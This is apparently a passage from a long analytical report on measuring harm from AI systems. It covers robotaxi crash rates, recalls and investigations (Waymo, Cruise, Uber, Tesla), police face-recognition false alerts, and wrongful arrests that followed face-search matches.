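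Waymo defends leaving out crashes in which its car was not touched because police records also omit untouched vehicles. This rule may favor robotaxis even though it applies equally to human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. In only one did a moving Waymo hit somebody and plausibly bear some responsibility. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. If bad stopping is the typical fault of a robotaxi, a rule that ignores crashes around an untouched, stopped car will miss a larger share of the harm caused by robotaxis than of the harm caused by human drivers.

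Robotaxis could also add traffic. Whether that causes more crashes overall depends on how many of their miles replace human driving. At 18 percent of the human injury rate, Waymo's service reduces injury crashes as long as more than 18 percent of its miles replace miles that a person would have driven. It probably meets that condition even with many empty miles, but not if most passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train. Waymo argues that total driving would have to increase by more than 80 percent before its service caused more crashes overall, but that doesn't follow, because the total doesn't show how many miles replaced human driving.

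### Tesla and the other operators

Other US companies must report their crashes but not their miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that their crash rates therefore cannot be known. In the period Understanding AI reviewed, Zoox reported five crashes with injuries and May Mobility reported two, including one in which the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel.

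Tesla reported two injury crashes of its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March. It redacts the crash descriptions, so outsiders can't judge what happened. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the formula used for deaths, a fleet would have to drive about 920,000 miles (3/3.25 million) without an injury crash before its record was good evidence that it does better than human drivers. To show that it does better than Waymo's average of 0.67 per million miles, it would need about 4.5 million.

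Tesla claimed one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver assistance system, in the third quarter of 2025, against a national average of one for about every 700,000 miles. This comparison is weak evidence about the software's safety because a human was supervising, most Autopilot miles are on freeways, and Tesla's cars are newer than average. Tesla's figure and the national average also use different definitions of a crash.

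Even the federal crash data can mislead. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects crashes with no operator for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Jang's full data also include 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, because companies collect cars that can't resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight. Using tows to measure severity would make robotaxi crashes look more severe than they are.

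In China, Apollo Go claims more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government publishes no crash data.

### False alerts on the street

Police publish both the number of faces scanned and the number of false alerts only for live face recognition. According to the Metropolitan Police's annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, its cameras in London scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. The police also recorded 962 arrests.

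The false alerts can be divided by either number:

false alerts per face = 10 / 3,147,436 ≈ 1 in 315,000

false alerts per alert = 10 / 2,077 ≈ 1 in 208

The rate per face matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera. It is based on only ten events, so its interval runs from about 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 660,000. An officer who has just received an alert and must decide how to approach the person needs the rate per alert.

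The share of alerts that are false depends on how many wanted people walk past, as well as on the software. The cameras gave about one correct alert for every 1,500 faces. If wanted people had been a hundred times rarer, the same software would have given about 21 correct alerts and still ten false ones, so about a third of its alerts would have been wrong. When Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the force's early trials, they could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Older software and a different watchlist could both have contributed.

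Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report concerned Black people. To know whether they face a higher rate, we would need to know how many of the scanned faces were theirs, which the cameras don't record. Even if half of the scanned faces were Black people's, eight or more of the ten false alerts would concern them by chance only about 5 percent of the time. The disparity deserves attention despite the small numbers, particularly since the laboratory tests of other software found similar gaps at lenient thresholds.

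These logs have other limits. A face is counted again each time its owner passes, so the three million faces belong to fewer than three million people. The police themselves decide which alerts were false. Nobody can count the wanted people the cameras missed, because that would require knowing who was in the crowd.

### Photograph searches and voice assistants

The number of photograph searches is roughly known, with British forces requesting more than 300,000 a year, but data on the outcome of each search are missing. To calculate a rate of harm, a force would have to record whether the search returned a candidate, whether officers acted on it, and whether independent evidence later confirmed or excluded that person. If one search in 10,000 led police to question or arrest the wrong person (an invented rate), there would be about 30 such people a year in Britain, and most could remain unknown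 outside the force. Known wrongful arrests show that the harm occurs, but they can't establish its rate because they become public mainly through lawsuits and journalists.

A log would also have to separate the searches in which the offender wasn't in the gallery, but police can't identify these until they have solved the case.

There seems to be no public rate for voice assistants comparable to crashes per mile or false alerts per face. The companies know how much their assistants are used, but accidental recordings and bad advice can easily go unnoticed. A company could estimate the rate of accidental recordings by asking a random sample of consenting households to review their recordings. To estimate injuries from bad advice, it would have to ask users afterwards what they did.

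### Counting incidents from the news

Where nobody measures exposure, researchers often use databases of AI incidents, which collect cases mainly from news reports. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well such a database tracks a harm that can be measured another way. They took 75 incidents with self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database and compared the monthly numbers since 2019 with the collisions that companies must report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

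The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, which means that one explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Allowing for a delay of up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to no more than 0.20. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while California recorded at least one collision in every month.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted the months in each series into phases, such as "rapid expansion" or a stable level of harm. The two classifications agreed in 15 percent of months, compared with about 10 percent expected by chance. A regulator relying on the news-based series would have learned almost nothing about which phase the collision reports showed.

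The raw number of incidents was flat between 2020 and 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, caused the incidents. That is plausible, but the decline could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with a constant rate.

Incident databases are better at showing that a kind of harm exists, and where a technology has come into use, than at measuring how often harm occurs. Abraham and colleagues could identify when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California, and when Cruise stopped, by reading the reports and not just counting them. A single well-documented case can also reveal a fault that no test had checked for. But ten reported wrongful arrests from face recognition and one reported injury from a voice assistant would not show that face recognition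 is ten times as dangerous, because an arrest leaves a court file while a voice assistant's bad answer usually leaves no record.

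## Crash investigations and recalls of self-driving cars

A crash rate counts all crashes of a given severity equally, whatever caused them. Investigators instead study a single crash, using the car's recordings, company documents and interviews to work out what led to it and what could have been done earlier to prevent it. Engineers need these findings to know what to repair. But investigators rarely see the many trips on which the same weaknesses did no harm, so they usually can't say how likely a similar crash is.

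### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's 2019 report. That left ample distance to stop. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crossing, and each time it changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency manoeuvres to prevent hard braking at false alarms, and this pause used up most of the remaining time.

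Such a pause is defensible only if somebody else is ready to brake. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them.

Uber's managers had weakened the human safeguard months earlier by cutting the crew from two operators to one. They also had no safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the immediate cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing causes.

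The New York Times reported days after the crash that Uber wanted to start a driverless service by the end of 2018, although its Arizona cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by their operators. The NTSB did not list this schedule among the causes. Uber might have made the same mistakes on a slower schedule, but it would have had less reason to remove the second operator while operators still had to intervene so often.

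### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

The fullest account is a January 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, but they are critical of the company. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and had lost track of the woman underneath. Cruise's cars were supposed to move out of traffic after a minor side collision, so the car dragged her while performing a fail-safe manoeuvre that would have been sensible if that classification had been correct.

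Nobody was on board and the manoeuvre took only seconds, so remote staff could not realistically have prevented it. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's managers knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day but did not mention it. They relied instead on a video, which some viewers may not have seen in full because of a poor internet connection. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

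Two months before the crash, California had allowed Cruise to offer paid rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over objections from city officials. Cruise was preparing to enter many more cities and had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue in 2025. These commercial stakes probably explain the managers' reluctance to volunteer bad news better than they explain the software fault.

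Cruise recalled 950 cars. A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, which for software is often an update. Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million driverless miles, so if the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was between 5 and 39 percent. Cruise could therefore have tested carefully and still missed the fault.

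### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Drivers in the US must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

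Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice for 3,067 cars filed on 10 December. Its software had long included a feature that makes a robotaxi move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, which unintentionally affected this feature. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out.

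Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October. The company sent out a software fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal update schedule. Every affected car already had it by the time Waymo filed the notice.

This explanation can account for only some of the reported violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, three months before Waymo released the software version it blamed.

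Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, since the rollout took 12 days. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations.

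A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo in Austin that correctly stopped for a bus picking up children. The car then prompted remote staff to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the driving software's priorities could not have prevented this, because the human safeguard had failed. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, so being better than human drivers may be a low standard here.

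On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy works. It covers 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished updating the cars.

That shows that the update did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Between the August release and 17 November, Waymo's cars drove about 26 million miles at the pace NHTSA gives. By the end of June 2026, they had driven roughly another 135 million. If half of the incidents fell in each period, the rate per mile would have dropped by about 80 percent. The true drop could be much smaller, because NHTSA gives no number beyond "a majority" and some reported incidents predate August.

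Waymo replied that its cars had "received no citations since March 2026", according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. In autumn 2025 its cars had committed an average of 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in Austin alone over the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. The absence of citations would therefore be strong evidence of improvement, provided that Waymo still drove near schools at the relevant times and the district was still issuing citations as before. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, so some violations may have gone unrecorded.

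### Floods, freeways and hand signals

Waymo filed four more recalls in 2026. The table gives the position when each notice appeared or was last amended.

| Filed | Cars | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on past a stopped school bus | Software update, finished before filing |
| 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slows but doesn't stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy in development |
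| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones | Software update, finished on 29 June |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy in development |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Moves off when the officer who stopped it is hidden from view | Software update, finished on 6 November |

The flood recall followed a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty robotaxi on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions the same day through weather controls and map changes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

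Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, while it was still sending out the school-bus correction. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Dave Cortese, a California state senator, had warned of "a tremendous risk" in the company's ambition to grow quickly.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for the first freeway recall, lists 13 times that Waymo cars entered construction zones. Six happened in Phoenix on two days in April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS that his car sped up among the construction signs while police chased it.

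Robotaxis with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, so these seven entries were not independent failures. Waymo's first recall, in 2024, followed a similar case in which two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other.

Waymo attributed the May entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It updated the software and began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, its cars entered closed lanes eight more times, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly used the shoulder.

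Waymo narrowed its operating conditions on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. Its cars entered closed lanes three more times on 9 November, according to a description of the filing in *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Such a limit works only if the company knows where the closures are. Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November, then took its driverless cars off freeways altogether.

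On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order stands until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Its cars still drive on ordinary streets, and it continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo says none of the 11 autumn entries involved a collision or injury.

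The other November recall followed a crash on 8 May. A robotaxi had stopped at the hand signal of a police officer directing traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The software had recognised the signal correctly but stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. Waymo says this is the only collision it has linked to the fault.

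### The child in Santa Monica

In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. The child had minor injuries. The company argued, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

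That comparison concerns reactions after the child appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, given the school, the hour and the young pedestrians nearby. A small difference in speed could have mattered a great deal, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At a constant rate of braking, slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour takes as much road as stopping completely from

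√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 miles per hour.

By this rough calculation, a car going about one mile per hour slower might have stopped just short of the child. Waymo could therefore be right that its car reacted better than a person would have, and NHTSA could still find that the car should have been going more slowly.

The NTSB opened its own investigation. A late November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, mentions both investigations but no findings from either.

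### Federal investigations of Tesla

NHTSA's investigations of Tesla mostly concern driver assistance, so they examine both what the software does and how well the car keeps its driver attentive. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and controls to Autopilot. NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024, after linking Autopilot to at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. At the same time, it opened a recall query to assess whether the remedy was adequate, because cars that had received it had also crashed. Drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

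Two other investigations concern Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable assistance system. NHTSA opened one in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, such as in sun glare or fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA opened the other in October 2025 over traffic violations such as running red lights. It began with 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

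The newest investigation concerns the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. NHTSA opened it one day after the car launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). At this stage, NHTSA has questions but has not established a defect.

### How a safe average can hide a repeated fault

Waymo responds to criticism of its recalls by citing its crash record of 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Critics object to its cars' faults around school buses and in construction zones. Both points can be valid, because a fault can recur every week with almost no effect on the crash rate.

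Suppose Waymo's cars wrongly pass a school bus once per million miles, and one such pass in a thousand injures a child (both numbers are invented). That would add 0.001 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's average of 0.67. Waymo's average is 82 percent below the human benchmark of about 3.8, and the added crashes would shrink that reduction by about 0.03 percentage points, too little to detect. Yet a fleet that drives four million miles a week would wrongly pass about 200 school buses a year and injure a child about once every five years.

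Shortly after NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". Violations across the fleet were already frequent enough that Waymo's engineers had noticed an increase, although the term may fairly describe how rarely a single car commits one.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, so the DMV could ban freeway driving without disputing the 82 percent.

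A passenger who takes a robotaxi instead of driving benefits from the lower average risk of injury, but a particular fault can also endanger people who may never ride in the car, such as a road worker behind a row of cones. Regulators therefore have good reason to act before such a fault hurts someone, even if the fleet as a whole prevents many more injuries than it causes.

The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, but that accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. This growth increases the disagreement because residents notice the number of accidents, while the company reports the rate.

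### Why a software repair is hard to verify

A large advantage of software recalls is that Waymo, which owns its cars, can update all of them within days or weeks, whereas many owners of ordinary cars never bring them in for a recall repair. However, the update may not fix the problem.

Hardware repairs can fail as well. NHTSA is also investigating a series of recalls for loose parts inside the batteries of electric trucks and buses. Volvo Trucks first recalled 13 trucks and expanded the recall to 174 within six months. Part of the difficulty was finding out which vehicles had the fault. Waymo estimates in its notices that 100 percent of the cars have the defect, since they all run the affected software, so the hard part is finding out in which situations the fault appears.

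If a bolt breaks because it is too weak, engineers can test a stronger one, which will usually solve the problem and is unlikely to affect the brakes. They can't assume the same of a change to learned software. The school-bus fault arose from an update to something else, and a later version could undo a correct repair.

The same violation can also have several causes. Waymo defined the school-bus defect narrowly, as a car that stops or is stopping and then moves off too early. Even if an update eliminated that behaviour, cars could still pass buses because they failed to recognise them or because a remote worker gave the wrong answer. This may explain part of the disagreement between Waymo and NHTSA. NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes of the later incidents as well as to judge the remedy.

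Replaying the original incident is a weak test of revised software. After the Tempe crash, Uber reported that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The engineers knew what had happened, so success in that case is little evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian on a different road. A better test varies the positions of the cones, the lighting, the traffic and the behaviour of other drivers. It also includes cases in which the car should move, because a robotaxi that stops at every cone would block open roads.

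Evidence from the road has to come from relevant encounters, because most miles contain no school bus or closed lane. Suppose the DMV wanted good evidence that Waymo's cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter. By the formula used for miles without a death, Waymo would have to show that its cars encountered about 3,000 varied closures without entering any. Repeated passes by the same row of cones are not independent, so they should not count separately.

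Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could count how often they encounter a stopped school bus or a closed lane and how often they respond wrongly. If it published both counts for each software version, outsiders could see whether a repair had worked and lasted.

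## Case reports: wrongful arrests and voice assistants at home

No agency investigates wrongful arrests the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Most public knowledge of these arrests comes from lawsuits, local reporters and police press conferences, while knowledge of harm from voice assistants comes from parents and class actions. Doctors would call this kind of evidence a case report, which is a detailed account of one patient. It can establish that a drug may damage the liver and suggest how, but not how often. Reports about face recognition and voice assistants also can't show how often harm occurs, and almost everyone who supplies the facts is a party to a dispute about them.

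### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025 a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake IDs through Clearview AI, a commercial service with billions of photographs collected from the internet. The search returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match.

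Early accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*, described a search with footage from the banks. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), police chief Dave Zibolski admitted that Fargo's own detectives had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs too. The difference matters because a forger can put anybody's picture on a card, so even a correct match to that picture may identify another victim of the fraud. The missing check was to send the bank's images to the state intelligence centre that Fargo normally used. Fargo police did this only in March 2026, and the centre identified other potential suspects, as Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes*.

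A Fargo detective then compared Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect, and concluded from the face, build and hair that they were the same woman. The detective already knew whom the software had suggested, and experiments have found that such knowledge makes people more willing to accept a match. A colleague who compared the pictures without knowing about the suggestion might have objected. Lipps's lawyers say that her face and build differ from those of the woman in the footage, who also lacks Lipps's neck tattoo.

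Checking where Lipps had been would have helped more than any comparison of faces. Police knew that she lived in Tennessee, but nobody contacted her, and her lawyers have found no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled. Prosecutors reviewed the case and a judge signed a nationwide warrant on 1 July. Either could have asked what connected her with Fargo apart from her appearance.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, though the face search may not be the only reason. Court records indicate that she was also resolving unrelated probation violations, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Her lawyers have seen an email sent to North Dakota officials on the day of the arrest, notifying them of it. Fargo police still did not interview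 her until December, which Zibolski blamed on the county having no easy way to tell his department that someone was in custody. An automatic notice to the detective could have shortened her detention by months, though it could not have prevented the arrest.

After Lipps was transferred to Fargo, her defence lawyer, Jay Greenwood, made a routine request for her bank records. They showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques more than 1,200 miles away at the time of the thefts, weeks before the judge signed the warrant. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest, having lost her house, her car and her dog.

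The dismissal was "without prejudice", so prosecutors may bring the charges again. Zibolski at first defended the investigation. In March 2026 he apologised for the damage to public trust, but did not apologise to Lipps, because the case was still open. He also barred detectives from using West Fargo's system and required a commander to approve each face search, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.

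Lipps sued the city of Fargo and detective Lucas Heck in September 2026 for $10 million. Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match* reports that the defendants deny that they broke the law, that Heck presented the match as a positive identification, and that investigators relied on it alone. The city acknowledges that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training. The court has not ruled. A win for Fargo would not necessarily mean that the arrest was lawful, because the defendants also claim immunity and blame parties outside the city's control.

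### Jalil Richardson and Robert Dillon

Two other wrongful arrests, both over crimes in Florida, began with searches by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office.

| | Angela Lipps | Jalil Richardson | Robert Dillon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image searched | Photograph on a fake ID | Surveillance footage of a car sale | Grainy restaurant footage |
| Reported score | None published | 85% | 93% |
| Who confirmed the match | A detective | The buyer of the car and his brother | A restaurant employee |
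| Distance from home to the crime | Over 1,200 miles | About 400 miles | Over 300 miles |
| Evidence of innocence | Bank records | Time sheets from work | Plate camera search, facial scar |
| Time in custody | 163 days | 86 days | One night |

In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and later learned it was stolen. A face recognition search of the surveillance footage returned a match to Richardson, a father of ten in Charlotte, North Carolina. He learned of the warrant when he called the police to his home about an unrelated disturbance (Action News Jax, *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*). Police held him for 33 days in North Carolina and 53 more in Jacksonville (Reason, *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*). Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer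 produced time sheets. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office denies that face recognition decided the matter. In its statement to Action News Jax, printed in *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, it points out that the buyer and his brother had each spent about half an hour with the seller, and that they picked Richardson from line-ups at separate times. This is better evidence than the police had against Dillon, whose witness allegedly never saw the crime. But both brothers were shown a man whom software had selected for his resemblance to the seller. With the invented numbers from the earlier line-up example, a detective who started at even odds would be 96 percent certain after two picks from fair line-ups, but only 61 percent certain after two picks of a lookalike, even if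 the brothers' errors were unrelated.

Prosecutors said the 85 percent match and the two identifications together gave probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The percentage should have added very little, because it measures how similar two templates are, and the same sheriff's office had already obtained a score of 93 for Dillon, who was also the wrong man.

Police had time to investigate before seeking Dillon's arrest. The crime took place on 2 November 2023, and the officer applied for a warrant almost nine months later, on 31 July 2024. In between, police telephoned Dillon, who told them that they had the wrong man and that skin cancer surgery had left him with a scar from his hairline to his nose, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). His lawyers at the ACLU allege that the warrant application left out this denial,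 his distinctive features, the poor quality of the image and the failure to find his vehicles on plate cameras. Dillon pledged the title to his truck to get out of jail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but he says people still approach him in public to ask about the case.

His lawsuit, filed in June 2026, named the Pinellas County sheriff as a defendant because the sheriff's office runs the FACESNXT database. The office replied that search results are never "matches" and that the officer who found probable cause was solely liable. It called the arrest "a people problem", according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. An amended complaint in July dropped the Pinellas sheriff. The city of Jacksonville Beach, its investigating officer, the Jacksonville sheriff and one of the sheriff's sergeants remain defendants.

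All sides agree that a face match alone cannot justify an arrest. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of Dillon's case in 2025 that he would probably throw anybody who brought him only a face match out of his office. The sides disagree about what additional evidence is enough. Waters's office counted a line-up as separate evidence, which the ACLU mostly does not.

### At least 15 arrests since 2019

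The ACLU knows of at least 15 people whom US police have wrongly arrested since 2019 after false face recognition results. It counts cases that have become public, usually through lawsuits and news reports. In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler named 14 people in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology*, and Richardson brought the count to 15.

The dates of the known wrongful arrests hardly show a trend, although the number of known cases is certainly growing and Yu and Wessler present such arrests as increasing. There were two in 2019, one in 2020, two in each year from 2021 to 2024, three in 2025 and, so far, one in 2026 (Richardson's).

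The list is probably incomplete for the last few years, however, because cases take a long time to surface. The ACLU gives both the arrest date and the date the case became public for twelve of the arrests, and the median gap is between nine and ten months. Christopher Gatlin's arrest in St. Louis took more than three years to become known, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. Police arrested Williams, who is from Oklahoma, in 2021 on Maryland warrants for bank fraud and held her for six months. Most people wrongly arrested in the second half of 2026 would not be on the list yet, and the true number could be rising or falling.

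Some cases may never become public. Yu and Wessler write that police concealed the face search from the court that issued the warrants for Williams. Wessler also says some officers deliberately avoid noting their use of AI, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail*, which relays a Fox News report. Defendants who never learn of the search have no reason to blame it. Others may accept a plea bargain, and people police question for an afternoon and release are unlikely to sue.

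The count also depends on how certain it must be that face recognition made the identification. Police in Minnesota held 19-year-old Kylese Perryman for five days in 2021 over a carjacking and robberies, although his work time sheets and phone data placed him elsewhere. The ACLU's Minnesota branch sued and blamed face recognition. *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2023) reports that county officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the software or a detective had identified him. Perryman is not among the 15. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group at New York University, counts at least 16 cases.

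The figure is therefore a minimum for arrests that followed a false match, but not necessarily for arrests caused by the match alone. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office would dispute that the match alone caused Richardson's arrest. Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. This is consistent with the higher false match rates that laboratories have measured for some groups, but it also reflects whom police search for, whom they arrest and who finds a lawyer. These causes can't be separated using the list alone.

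### The software, its use or both

The known cases are very similar. The software returned a match who resembled the suspect, a person confirmed the resemblance, and the police obtained a warrant without finding out where the matched person had been at the time of the crime. The confirmation often came from a witness looking at a line-up, and in other cases from an officer comparing photographs. Arrests often went ahead despite visible differences from the suspect. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man police wanted.

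Warnings can also get lost as a lead passes from one organisation to another. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent a security image to an email list of police and private investigators. An unknown subscriber ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties learned only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's investigation. A guess by software now looked like an identification by a person, which could happen without anyone lying. Something similar happened in Fargo, where detectives acted on a search without knowing which picture it had used.

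An arrest can go wrong even when the software makes no mistake. In a case that became public in autumn 2026, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the face in two photographs that a sex offender had sent to an undercover officer. The software, FACESNXT, correctly identified the man in them, a supermarket assistant manager, and police arrested him. But the offender had copied the pictures from the manager's Facebook page, Biometric Update reports. Lipps's case may be similar, but it isn't publicly known whether the picture on the fake ID was hers.

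West Fargo's police had the same result from the software as Fargo's but arrested nobody. The result alone was therefore not enough to put Lipps in jail; somebody had to treat it as an identification.

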